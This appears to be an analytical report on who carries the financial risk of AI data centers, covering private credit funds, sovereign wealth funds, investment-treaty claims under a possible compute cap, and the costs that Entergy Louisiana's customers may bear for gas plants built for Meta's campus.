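The OECD estimated that AI accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025. The Financial Stability Board compares this with an average of 17% over the previous five years, while the Bank of England gives 9% for 2024. If the 17% and 9% figures measured the same thing, AI's share would have averaged about 19% from 2020 to 2023 and then halved in 2024, when the boom was well under way. More likely, one figure counts deals and the other counts dollars, or they cover different sets of companies.

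*How Much AI Exposure Do You Really Have?* gives a much lower estimate. Its author, Payne, a strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, puts AI at less than 5% of private credit transactions since 2023 and a similarly small share of the $2 trillion market. Payne must be counting a narrower group of borrowers than the OECD, or using a different set of deals, because the choice of years cannot explain the gap. If AI made up 34% of the deals in 2025, its share since 2023 could be below 5% only if less than 15% of all the deals in that period took place in 2025.

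The two pictures differ less on what funds hold than on what they have recently bought, because older loans to healthcare, software and services companies still fill most portfolios. A fund that replaced a fifth of its loans each year and matched the OECD's average would have had 14% to 20% of its money in AI at the end of 2025, depending on which baseline is right. The typical fund probably has less, because the Financial Stability Board describes its exposure as relatively small and notes that AI loans are larger than others. A few big managers must hold a disproportionate amount.

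The effect on a saver depends on several shares multiplied together:

loss = *w* × *a* × *L* × (1 + *b*)

*w* is the share of the saver's money in private credit, *a* is the share of the fund's loans that went to AI, *L* is the fraction of those loans that the fund loses, and *b* is the amount the fund has borrowed for each dollar its investors put in. Suppose a pension fund has 5% of its assets in a private credit fund, 15% of that fund's loans are to AI projects, the fund loses 30% of their value, and it has borrowed 80 cents for each dollar from investors. The pension fund would lose about 0.4% of its assets, which its members would hardly notice, and the bank that lent to the private credit fund would lose nothing.

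An insurer has less room to absorb losses. If it directly holds 10% of its assets in private credit, with the same AI share and loss rate, it loses 0.45% of its assets. If its capital is 8% of assets, that is nearly 6% of its capital, a significant loss for its owners but not a threat to its customers. The 30% loss rate is also pessimistic for investment-grade bonds backed by a hyperscaler's promise.

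Exposure is likely to rise. In a forecast cited by the Financial Stability Board, Morgan Stanley expects private credit to supply $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that companies will spend on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2028. That equals at least 40% of the market for loans to medium-sized companies at the end of 2024, though much of the $800 billion would probably be investment-grade debt, which the narrow definition of private credit excludes.

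Savers with a broad bond index fund also hold AI debt, because these funds buy hyperscalers' bonds. The five hyperscalers accounted for only 3% of outstanding investment-grade corporate bonds in dollars at the end of 2025, but for over 15% of those issued in 2026 up to early May, the Bank of England reports. These bonds are safer than a campus loan because a hyperscaler repays them from its whole business.

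### The withdrawal limits of 2026

Since about 2020, managers have sold more private credit to individuals, who are less willing than pension funds to lock up their money for years. Many of the American funds sold to individuals are business development companies, a legal form for funds that lend to private businesses. The newer ones sell shares continuously and usually offer to buy back up to 5% of them each quarter. If investors ask for more, the manager can refuse the excess. Funds set this limit because their loans last for years and would fetch a poor price in a rushed sale.

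In 2026 investors asked to withdraw much more. They worried about the quality of the funds' loans, especially those to older software companies, according to The Business Times' *Apollo caps private credit fund again as 14.7% look to exit* (2026). AI was partly responsible, since new models had made investors doubt that some software businesses would survive. AI was helping to drive individuals out of private credit funds while also attracting private credit to data centers.

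According to KSL's *Blue Owl flagship fund withdrawal requests slow as private credit turmoil eases*, Blue Owl applied the 5% limit to its flagship fund, Blue Owl Credit Income Corp., and to Blue Owl Technology Income Corp., which lends heavily to software companies. In February, it had also ended regular buybacks at an older, smaller fund, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, and begun selling loans to return money to that fund's investors. Withdrawal requests at the flagship slowed again in the third quarter.

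These funds lend mainly to companies, and none is a data center fund. Blue Owl's 80% of Hyperion is a property stake held by a different part of its business. The limits were a sign of how individual investors felt about private credit and gave outsiders very little information about Hyperion.

Apollo reported that its fund Apollo Debt Solutions has about $26 billion of assets. In September, investors asked to withdraw 14.7% of its shares, down from 16.8% a quarter earlier, and Apollo paid out 5%, about $700 million. That implies the shares were worth roughly $14 billion, so the fund had probably borrowed most of the other $12 billion, or about 85 cents for each dollar of shareholders' money.

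Such a limit can increase requests. When investors ask for 14.7% and the fund pays 5%, each receives about a third of the amount requested, so somebody who wants $100,000 back has to ask for nearly $300,000 or apply again next quarter. Apollo said that most of September's requests were repeats, and that investors who had applied during the year would have about 75% of their requested money back. The falling totals may therefore overstate the remaining demand to leave. Trouble continued in some places, though. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that the Australian manager Metrics froze some of its funds.

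These firms kept raising money for AI after limiting withdrawals. In November, two months after capping withdrawals, Apollo helped lead the debt sale for SpaceX's chips. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts the deal at $32 billion, below the roughly $44 billion that CNA reported when the notes were priced. Large institutions, which had not been asking for their cash back, bought into the deal. Individuals supply only about 13% of private credit, so a fund manager can lose some of their money to withdrawals and still finance a campus with insurers' money.

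Some private credit funds had also become more selective about AI and data center deals because of credit quality, according to Business Standard. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI's financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Good borrowers could still find money elsewhere. Pure Data Centers, a London developer, dropped a planned bond sale because banks and other traditional lenders offered better terms, EnterpriseAM reports. It then arranged a $780 million facility that can grow by another $1.1 billion.

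### Sovereign funds as owners

Abu Dhabi has gone furthest. Its state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 created MGX, an AI investment company, in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, it named MGX as one of four initial equity funders, along with SoftBank, Oracle and OpenAI itself. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years but did not say how much of it MGX would provide.

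MGX does not necessarily own part of every site with the Stargate name. The Michigan campus, for instance, belongs to a joint venture between Related Digital and Blackstone, and Oracle rents it. MGX's role in Stargate therefore suggests that it intends to invest a lot, but does not show which buildings it would lose money on.

In October 2025, MGX, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers from funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian bank, in a deal that valued the company at about $40 billion including debt. Aligned had more than 5 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity across 50 campuses in North and South America. The buyers expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026.

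MGX was on the buyers' side twice, because it also co-founded the AI Infrastructure Partnership with BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and Microsoft in 2024. The Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, one of Singapore's two big state investors, joined later as anchor investors. The partnership set out to raise $30 billion of equity and invest up to $100 billion including debt. At that ratio, a 30% fall in the value of its sites would wipe out the owners' money, including Kuwait's and Singapore's, before the lenders lost anything.

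Singapore's other state investor, GIC, agreed in 2024 to take 37.5% of a venture worth more than $15 billion with the data center company Equinix. CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, took another 37.5%. A Canadian pensioner can therefore own part of AI sites through one fund and lend to them through another.

In September 2025 Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, formed a partnership with the asset manager Blue Owl that began with more than $3 billion of data center assets. That December the fund's AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

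Saudi Arabia has concentrated on building at home. Its Public Investment Fund owns Humain, an AI company that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. Humain planned close to 2 gigawatts of data centers by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034. DataVolt, a private Saudi developer, separately announced plans to invest $20 billion in American data centers and energy. These figures are announced plans, and scaling back a plan for 2034 would cost a government much less than writing off a finished campus.

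Gulf states are also exposed through their banks. First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lent to Khazna Data Centers through a ten-year, $2.6 billion facility in 2025, EnterpriseAM reports. Khazna belongs to G42, and Abu Dhabi's state investors are the biggest shareholders in both banks. If Khazna's sites lost their value, Abu Dhabi would be exposed as both borrower and lender. First Abu Dhabi Bank has since become a lender to Pure Data Centers, which extends its exposure to Europe.

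### When a government is both signatory and owner

A cap on AI computing that left out the Gulf would encourage developers to move their chips there, so an international agreement would need the UAE and Saudi Arabia to sign. Those governments would be limiting companies that they own, and unlike pension funds, they could refuse to sign. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoon would advise on the security case for a cap while chairing a company that stood to lose from it.

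Such a government might welcome a cap that applied only in the United States but resist a worldwide one. MGX could gain from a freeze on new American sites, which would make Aligned's finished buildings scarcer and send customers to Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building a 1-gigawatt Stargate campus for OpenAI. A worldwide limit on training runs would remove that advantage and could also reduce the value of MGX's shares in OpenAI and xAI.

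Ownership also gives a government something to bargain with. It could agree to sign in return for permission to keep existing sites, a guaranteed supply of chips, or a share of the inference work that a treaty still allowed. The United States has leverage too, because Gulf campuses run on American-designed chips and need American export licenses. Because of these stakes, a Gulf state would probably want more in return for signing, but it could still be persuaded. Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over $1 trillion, mostly outside AI, so the state could afford to lose money on data centers if it thought the security case was strong enough.

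China would be in a similar position because its state-owned telecoms operators run large data centers, so the government would lose money under a limit it had negotiated. But Beijing can order those companies to comply without asking an outside partner, whereas MGX would also have to consider the interests of BlackRock and the other partners in its American sites.

### Could a sovereign fund claim compensation under an investment treaty?

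Many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration without going through that country's courts. The investor normally needs a treaty between its home state and the state that caused the loss. The United States has no such treaty in force with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. Its trade and investment framework agreements with them provide for talks between officials but give investors no right to arbitration. MGX therefore could not bring such a claim directly over Aligned's American campuses.

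Temasek and GIC have a better starting point because the US-Singapore free trade agreement, in force since 2004, allows investors to bring claims. It requires compensation for expropriation, including indirect measures with an equivalent effect. Under a side letter, however, non-discriminatory rules that protect public welfare count as indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. Another clause lets each government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. A cap that Congress adopted because it feared dangerous AI, and applied equally to American owners, would fit both exceptions well.

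A Gulf fund could try to invest through a Singaporean company, but a shell company would probably not get the agreement's protection. The United States can deny it to a company that outsiders own and that does no substantial business in Singapore.

State-owned investors have won money elsewhere. Masdar, an Abu Dhabi energy company that Mubadala then owned, invested in Spanish solar power through a Dutch subsidiary. After Spain cut its subsidies, Masdar brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty and won €64.5 million in 2018. The tribunal rejected Spain's argument that Masdar was an arm of the UAE and could not sue as an investor. It found for Masdar largely because Spanish officials had given the plants specific written commitments about their payments. A fund with a similar written promise that a campus could keep operating would have a stronger claim than one that had only assumed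 the law would stay the same.

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is closer to an order to shut a campus. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, brought a treaty claim for several billion euros after Germany sped up the closures in 2011. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received about €1.4 billion of that and dropped its case. Germany was also under pressure from its own constitutional court, which had ruled that the companies deserved compensation.

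Both claims relied on an energy investment treaty that the United States never joined. No known arbitration award deals with a limit on computing. Governments have successfully defended broad health rules in other sectors. In 2016, for example, a tribunal rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over cigarette packaging restrictions. A limit on training runs that left a campus free to sell inference would be more like the packaging rule than the nuclear closures.

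Governments may face a greater legal risk from capping European sites than American ones. France and the UAE signed an investment treaty in 1991, and the Emirati investor MGX is a partner in a planned 1.4-gigawatt AI campus near Paris. If France imposed a cap on its own, MGX could at least argue that the treaty protected it.

It would have a much weaker case if the UAE had also signed the cap. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when two states make successive treaties on the same subject, the earlier one applies only where it is compatible with the later one. An arbitrator might decide that an investment treaty and a compute treaty cover different subjects, so negotiators would be wise to include a clause saying that no investor can claim compensation for complying with the cap. A Gulf government would presumably want something in return for agreeing to that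 clause.

In the United States, a sovereign fund can also rely on the Takings Clause, which the Supreme Court extended to foreign owners from friendly countries in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931). If a cap restricted a campus without seizing it, MGX would have the same difficult case to make as an American owner.

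## The utilities that build power plants for a campus

Entergy Louisiana's customers may have to pay part of the cost of the three gas plants the utility is building for Meta's Hyperion campus and the seven more it has asked to build. Unlike the insurers, pension funds and sovereign funds that put money into AI campuses, these customers did not choose to be exposed to these costs. Meta has agreed to pay for the plants for 15 or 20 years, but gas plants usually run longer.

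### How a regulated utility earns money

A regulated utility is a monopoly whose prices a state commission sets. Louisiana's is the Public Service Commission, which has five elected members. Customers' bills repay the utility for fuel, staff, interest and taxes. They also repay the cost of each plant in yearly slices over its working life (depreciation). The utility makes no profit on any of this. Its profit is a return on the money that its shareholders have invested:

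yearly profit = *B* × *e* × *r*

*B* is the rate base, the value of the plants and lines on which regulators let the utility earn a return. *e* is the share of that value financed by equity, and *r* is the allowed return. A $1 billion plant half financed by equity, with an allowed return of 9.7%, earns a profit of $48.5 million in its first year. The profit then shrinks as depreciation reduces the rate base, so a utility that wants its profit to grow has to keep building.

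The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a regulated utility has a reason to overbuild whenever its allowed return exceeds what its investors require. Regulators try to prevent this by approving only what customers need, but a data center that wants gigawatts of power is strong evidence of need. Fortune (2025) describes big technology customers as a way for regulated utilities to justify new plants. Entergy's shares hit record highs after Meta announced the Louisiana campus in December 2024.

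Entergy Louisiana's *Formula Rate Plan Rider Schedule FRP* (2024) lets regulators adjust the utility's rates periodically by formula, without a full rate case. Entergy says the yearly adjustment uses its actual costs and revenue and that the plan caps its profit margins. The plan renewed in 2024 allows a return of about 9.3% to 10.1%, and shareholders finance roughly half of the rate base. The calculations below assume that the return is 9.7% and that shareholders finance exactly half.

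The three approved plants and a transmission line should cost $4.36 billion. Once all of it is in the rate base, it would add about $212 million a year to Entergy's profit, or between $203 million and $220 million across the allowed range of returns. Shareholders would have to put up about $2.2 billion to earn that profit. The whole Entergy group, which also serves Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas, earned $1.81 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and nine months of the extra profit would be about 9% of that.

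The true figure may be lower, because a utility earns no return on equipment that a customer pays for directly. Meta is paying for the substations and lines that serve only its campus. The agreement may also require Meta to pay for part of the plants, but that passage is redacted in the public copy.

The plants have not opened yet, but a utility can sometimes earn a return during construction. Entergy (2026) listed returns on construction work in progress among the reasons its third-quarter profit rose from $694 million to $940 million. Unusual weather accounted for $88 million of the increase.

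### Three plants and a 63% overrun

On August 20, 2025, the commission approved a settlement authorizing the three plants, over the objection of one commissioner, Davante Lewis. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) lists the parties as Entergy, the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association. Parts of the filing are under seal. Two of the plants, called Franklin Farms, will stand next to the campus and should open in December 2028. The third, Waterford 5, is in St. Charles Parish, near New Orleans, and should open a year later.

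Waterford 5 will now cost $1.755 billion, 63% more than the $1.079 billion Entergy first estimated, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar*, a report by the New Orleans public radio station WWNO on the company's quarterly filing. In an earlier filing, Entergy blamed soft ground, which requires 120-foot piles and a raised site, and higher prices for labor and equipment. Franklin Farms and the transmission line are cheaper than planned, so the whole project is only about 10% over its original $3.956 billion.

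Every plant has a capacity of 754 megawatts. Judging by cost per megawatt, Waterford 5 seems closer to the current norm than Franklin Farms.

| Plants | Forecast cost | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin Farms (two plants) | $2.244 billion | 1,508 MW | $1,490 |
| Waterford 5 | $1.755 billion | 754 MW | $2,330 |
| Seven proposed plants | $12.9 billion | 5,278 MW | $2,440 |

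Entergy has therefore allowed for higher prices in its plans for the seven proposed plants, which makes another 63% overrun less likely. A 20% overrun would still add $2.6 billion to their cost.

Under the profit formula, a cost overrun that regulators accept increases Entergy's profit. The extra $676 million at Waterford 5 would add about $33 million to the company's first-year profit. The commission declined to cap the plants' costs. It can still review Entergy's spending after construction, but Logan Burke, who runs the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, told WWNO that regulators very rarely refuse to let a utility recover its costs.

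Regulators sometimes refuse to let a utility charge customers for what it spent. In 2019, South Carolina's commission stopped a utility from recovering $1.962 billion spent on an abandoned nuclear project, because the utility had withheld important information. Miller (2026) cited that case to the Louisiana commission in *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*. Susan Stevens Miller, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, filed the motion for Burke's group and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy organization.

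### Seven more plants under a fast-track rule

Entergy applied for the other seven plants in March 2026. Four would be in Richland Parish and three near an existing power station in Pointe Coupee Parish. Entergy expects to open them in 2030 and 2031. Together, the ten plants could produce 7,540 megawatts, about one and a half times what Meta plans to use at its 5-gigawatt campus. Part of the difference is reserve capacity for when a plant breaks down or closes for maintenance.

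Press accounts put the cost of this second request at either more than $15 billion or $21.37 billion. Biz New Orleans' *Data Center Boom Raises New Pollution Concerns* gives $12.9 billion for the plants, about $1.5 billion for transmission and at least $700 million for batteries, a total of $15.1 billion. Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists, writing in The Lens, gives "more than $15 billion". He is almost certainly counting the same items, since his $13.6 billion for new generation is the plants plus the batteries.

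WWNO reports $21.37 billion as the cost of the whole plan but gives no breakdown. The $6.3 billion above the $15.1 billion figure may be equipment that Meta would pay for directly, interest during construction, or an allowance for overruns. Entergy would earn nothing on equipment that Meta bought. Its first-year profit would be about $730 million on $15.1 billion, or just over $1 billion on $21.37 billion. If the lower figure is right, the ten plants and their lines, including the approved project, would earn about $940 million a year, as much as the whole Entergy group earned in the third quarter of 2026. Shareholders would have to invest nearly $10 billion.

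The application is moving quickly because of the Lightning Directive, a rule the commission adopted by four votes to one in December 2025. Louisiana utilities normally have to seek bids from other power companies before building a plant. The directive lets Entergy skip that step and build the plants itself, and the commission expects to finish the case in less than nine months. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the rule could leave other customers paying up to 75% of a data center's power costs. That figure is based on the minimum the rule would accept, and Entergy's estimate for Meta is much better for other customers.

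Three groups, including the Louisiana Landowners Coalition, sued the commission on November 9. They argue that the commission broke the state constitution by adopting the directive without telling the public what was changing. Landowners have their own reason to object, since a finding that the project serves a public necessity would help Entergy take land for power lines. Entergy has already gone to court over 14 tracts for the approved project's transmission line. As of its November report, it had acquired only 41 of the 320 tracts it needs.

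A separate case is about what Meta must disclose. Meta is not a party to the proceedings, so opponents cannot question it directly. An administrative law judge ruled that it had to provide evidence of its planned investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand. On August 12, the commission rejected that ruling by three votes to one, as McEwen (2026), in *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, reported. Arbaje writes that none of the three commissioners in the majority explained why the judge was wrong. Earthjustice appealed in late September to a state court in Baton Rouge, and asked it to halt the case until Meta had produced the information. (An Entergy vice president had written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions on two occasions, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*.)

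As of December 2, 2026, the commission was scheduled to vote on the seven plants on December 16, and opponents were asking a judge to block the vote (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Entergy had settled with the commission's staff, which makes approval more likely. If a court struck down the directive, Entergy would probably have to seek competing bids, which would delay the plants but not prevent them.

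Entergy is already making commitments on the assumption that the plants will be built. *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Entergy has signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to supply ten new Louisiana plants. A buyer with a firm contract normally pays for pipeline space even if it doesn't use it. If these are the ten plants for Meta, which seems likely because the number matches, somebody will owe money for that space even if the commission rejects the application.

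### A 15-year contract for plants that run for decades

Meta buys its power through Laidley LLC, a company it set up for the project, under a contract tied to the approved plants. Kunkel (2025), in *Direct Testimony*, says the contract runs for 15 years and that Laidley can extend it three times by five years each, for a total of up to 30 years. Kunkel is a consultant at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a nonprofit that often criticizes investment in gas. She was working from a draft, because Entergy and Meta were still renegotiating the contract to cover a larger campus. According to Burke, the final contract also runs for 15 years.

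The contract protects other customers reasonably well while it lasts. If Meta uses less power than planned, it still owes a minimum monthly charge, which Entergy says is high enough to cover the yearly cost of the plants, including staff and maintenance. If Laidley ends the contract early, it owes a termination payment, partly backed by credit insurance and a guarantee from its parent company. Burke says Meta has also agreed to pay more during the contract to cover the overrun at Waterford 5. Entergy told Meta about the overrun in January 2026, and Meta told Entergy in February to keep building.

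If Meta does not renew, the remaining cost falls on everyone else. The amount is

unpaid cost = *C* × (1 − *t* / *n*)

where *C* is the cost of the plants, *t* is the number of years that Meta pays and *n* is the number of years over which customers repay the plants. The three approved plants cost about $4.0 billion. If *n* is 30, about $2.0 billion would be unpaid when the contract ends after 15 years. One extension would reduce that to $1.3 billion and two would reduce it to $0.7 billion. Kunkel asked the commission to require a 25-year initial term for this reason, but it approved the project with 15.

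Other customers would also owe interest, taxes and shareholders' profit on the unpaid amount. If Entergy borrows at 5.5% and pays about 25% tax on its profit, the three plants would cost these customers about $320 million in the sixteenth year, not counting fuel and staff. That is nearly a tenth of the $3.3 billion a year that Entergy Louisiana was collecting from all its customers when Kunkel testified. The bill would fall each year after that.

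The seven proposed plants come with a 20-year contract. Entergy estimates that customers will have paid off about 75% of the plants' $13.6 billion cost by the time the contract ends, leaving about $3.4 billion. Repaying the cost evenly over 30 years would leave a third, or $4.5 billion, after 20 years. Entergy must therefore expect to recover the money faster, perhaps through the advance payments that Meta has promised.

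These sums overstate the loss if the plants are still useful. Entergy argues that it will need them in the 2040s even if Meta leaves, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know*. It says it could use them instead of building other plants for its growing number of customers. Kunkel accepts the logic but disputes the forecast. If demand grows more slowly than Entergy expects, it would not have needed all those other plants, and customers would be paying for unneeded capacity. Meta might also give notice too late, after Entergy had started or even finished building the other plants, which would leave customers with both sets.

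### Who guarantees the contract now

Two months after the commission's vote, Meta announced a joint venture with Blue Owl that changed the ownership of the campus. Beignet, the company that issued the venture's bonds, registered in Delaware on the day of the vote. Miller argues that the change in ownership undid much of the protection regulators thought they had approved. She says Laidley now belongs to Beignet, which has signed no guarantee and owns only its interest in the campus. She also points out that Meta can leave its leases after four years, while the power contract is based on having a customer for 15.

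Miller probably overstates the problem. A company that signs a guarantee usually remains bound after it sells the subsidiary, unless the guarantee provides otherwise, and Entergy's lawyers probably made sure that this parent would. But Miller also asked the commission, in the motion, to obtain a guarantee that doesn't cap the parent's total liability, which implies that the existing one does. Entergy would have to collect anything above that cap from Laidley.

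If Meta left in 2033 and no new tenant arrived, Laidley would owe Entergy minimum charges for more than a decade and have no rent to pay them with. Entergy and the bondholders might then compete for the same money. Miller asked for a legal opinion on who would be paid first. The bondholders would have a reason to keep paying the power bill, though, because a campus without electricity would be worth very little to a buyer.

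### What regulators have required

Louisiana's protections are mostly terms in individual contracts that the public cannot read. In July 2025, by contrast, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio adopted a tariff, a published set of prices and conditions, for new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio.

| | Entergy Louisiana and Meta | AEP Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Form | confidential contracts with one customer | public tariff for new data centers above 25 MW |
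| Length | 15 years for three plants, 20 for seven more | up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up |
| Minimum payment | monthly charge, amount secret | 85% of the power the customer signed up for |
| Leaving early | termination payment, partly guaranteed | exit fee |
| What the utility builds | power plants and lines | lines only |

Ohio's customers can check the tariff's terms, which are the same for every large data center. Requests for power from AEP Ohio reportedly fell by more than half after it introduced the tariff, which suggests that many had been speculative. But the two utilities carry different risks. AEP Ohio does not own power plants, so its customers would not have to pay for one if a data center closed. The independent companies that own Ohio's plants take that risk, though customers still pay more when demand pushes up market prices.

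Entergy's customers in Mississippi have less protection. According to Earthjustice, a state law allows utilities and data centers to sign secret contracts and removes some of the regulators' usual oversight. *In the Dark*, a report on Mississippi by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics, recommends standard terms much like Ohio's, with a minimum contract length, formulas for minimum charges and exit fees, and collateral.

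Louisiana has begun to set its own general rules. On October 29, 2026, the state announced conditions for companies that want its data center tax exemptions, including a commitment to protect existing customers from infrastructure costs, according to Biz New Orleans' *Entergy Reports 35% Increase in Quarterly Earnings*. These conditions give the state some leverage over those companies, but they do not determine who pays for a plant in 2045.

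### Do Meta's payments help other customers?

Laura Beauchamp, a vice president at Entergy, said that Meta would save other customers $2.6 billion over 20 years and that rates "will not go up because of Meta" (Gallinaro 2026, in *Entergy*). A utility spreads its large fixed costs, such as those of existing lines and plants, over everyone's bills. If Meta pays more than it costs to serve, the surplus covers some of those fixed costs. The claimed saving is about $130 million a year, or roughly 4% of the $3.3 billion that Entergy Louisiana collected.

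Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* reports that the consulting firm Brattle modelled one very large new customer under dozens of scenarios in four American power markets. Depending on the scenario, other customers' rates fell by as much as 6% or rose by as much as 9%. Other customers did better when the grid had spare capacity, when the new customer used the power it had asked for, and when the rules made it pay for what it needed. Louisiana does badly on spare capacity, because Entergy is building ten plants. Entergy's minimum charges help with the other two conditions, at least until the contracts end.

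If Entergy's estimate of the savings is right and covers both contracts, other customers would nearly break even if all ten plants were worthless when Meta left, and would come out ahead if the plants kept even a tenth of their unpaid value. The $2.65 billion of savings, spread evenly over 20 years, is worth about $1.3 billion today at a discount rate of 7.6%, the average of Entergy's allowed return and a 5.5% interest rate. At the same rate, the $3.4 billion left on the seven plants after 20 years is worth about $0.8 billion today. Adding the $2.0 billion left on the approved plants after 15 years brings the total to about $1.5 billion.

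That result is better than Entergy's critics suggest, but it relies on a savings estimate from the two companies that want the plants. Outsiders cannot check the estimate without the contract, and Arbaje compares Louisiana's customers to co-signers on a lease they aren't allowed to see.

Some costs also fall outside the minimum charges. Other customers will help pay for the transmission line, which Entergy now expects to cost $363.5 million, and for other infrastructure. Entergy plans to include the cost of fuel for Meta's plants in a charge that all its customers share. If Meta's demand makes gas or wholesale power more expensive, everyone's bill will go up. Kunkel asked the commission to give other customers a credit for the increase.

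She argues more broadly in IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout*, published in November 2026, that ten more gas plants would make the region more dependent on gas, whose price she expects to rise and become more volatile, and would probably require new pipelines that also raise prices. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that data center growth could add $14 billion to $26 billion to Louisiana's wholesale electricity costs by 2041, but it does not say how much of that other customers would pay. IEEFA and the Union are not independent critics of the approved plants, since Kunkel testified for the Union and Burke's group. Both also oppose new gas plants for environmental reasons. Their point about the length of the contracts still holds, because the $3.4 billion figure is Entergy's own estimate.

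### A stake that customers did not choose

Unlike a bondholder, who can sell, a household in Entergy Louisiana's territory cannot switch to another utility. When Meta's contracts end, about $5.4 billion of the cost of all ten plants would still be unpaid. If that were spread equally over the company's million or so customers, each would owe around $5,000. Factories and other large users would pay much of the total, so a typical household's share would be smaller, and Entergy would collect it over many years.

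Customers who worry about this bill have a reason to oppose the plants before they are built. According to Alford and Jacobs, Lewis, the commissioner who voted against the approved plants, said in December that few people had asked him to vote for the seven new ones, while opposition from landowners, environmentalists and other activists was growing. Once Entergy has built the plants, the same customers will be better off if Meta stays and renews its contracts for as long as possible. Like Meta's bondholders, they would then benefit from keeping the campus busy, and a compute cap that emptied it could raise their electricity bills.

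## How the stakes grew from 2022 to 2026

At the end of 2022, the five hyperscalers had promised $71 billion of rent on leases that had not yet begun. By autumn 2026 the figure was about $1.3 trillion. A wider range of people and institutions also had money at stake in AI sites, including insurers, sovereign funds and the customers of a Louisiana utility. The amount of money and the range of holders need separate measures because either can grow with little change in the other. For example, a company that sells twice as many bonds to the same insurers puts more money at stake without adding a holder.

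### The yearly totals

Unstarted leases are the easiest item to follow, because US accounting rules make companies disclose them in a footnote. Moody's added up the hyperscalers' footnotes for 2022 to 2025. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, repeated the sum for the investment site Second Order using filings available in late November 2026, and got $1,304 billion. Part of that total is easy to check. In Sean's figures, Meta's unstarted leases grew by 27.5% in the third quarter, from $279 billion to about $356 billion, and the $68 billion that Meta signed in July accounts for most of the increase.

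Microsoft's reported leases grew even faster, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $329.1 billion in June 2026. Some of those leases still depend on conditions in the contracts, according to BTW Media.

Bond totals vary more because each analyst includes different companies. For 2025, Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* gives $83 billion. Vlastelica's (2025) *Big Tech's debt binge raises risk* cites Bloomberg data showing $108 billion by late November, more than three times the average of the previous nine years. The stock-market site NiftyTrader gives $121 billion of American bonds for the whole year, compared with an average of $28 billion from 2020 to 2024. Morgan Stanley, which also includes companies in related sectors, put the total in the American investment-grade market at $170 billion, up from $44 billion in 2024, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing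 boom tests US bond market*.

The capital spending column below covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums from their cash flow statements. The 2025 figure comes from The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech’s AI spending spills into bond market* (2025), and the 2026 figure is a Morgan Stanley forecast from June, reported in Khaleej Times' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026).

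| Year | Leases not yet begun | Hyperscaler bonds | Wider AI borrowing, US investment grade | Capital spending | Funders making their first large AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $71 billion | $28 billion (2020–24 average) | no figure | about $150 billion | none |
| 2023 | $152 billion | same average | no figure | about $150 billion | private lenders against chips |
| 2024 | $231 billion | same average | $44 billion | about $230 billion | sovereign and pension funds, as owners |
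| 2025 | $662 billion | $121 billion | $170 billion | over $350 billion | buyers of single-campus bonds, guarantors of other firms' rent, a utility's customers |
| 2026 | $1,304 billion (latest filings) | $254 billion (to September) | $306 billion (to August) | about $700 billion (forecast) | buyers of investment-grade chip debt, bond buyers in several new currencies, buyers of new hyperscaler shares |

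(The 2026 bond figure includes SpaceX and bonds in all currencies. Without the $72 billion sold in other currencies, it would be $182 billion, still half as much again as in all of 2025.)

The growth began in 2023, when leases signed but not yet started more than doubled, while capital spending hardly changed.

The shift to borrowing was also more sudden than the yearly totals suggest. Morgan Stanley counted $132 billion of debt issued by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in the American investment-grade market by September 2026, about 25 times the total a year earlier, according to 高, in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来*. That implies only about $5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds that September, Meta $30 billion in October and Alphabet $17.5 billion in dollars in early November. Those three sales, within about ten weeks, made up more than half of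 the $121 billion for the year.

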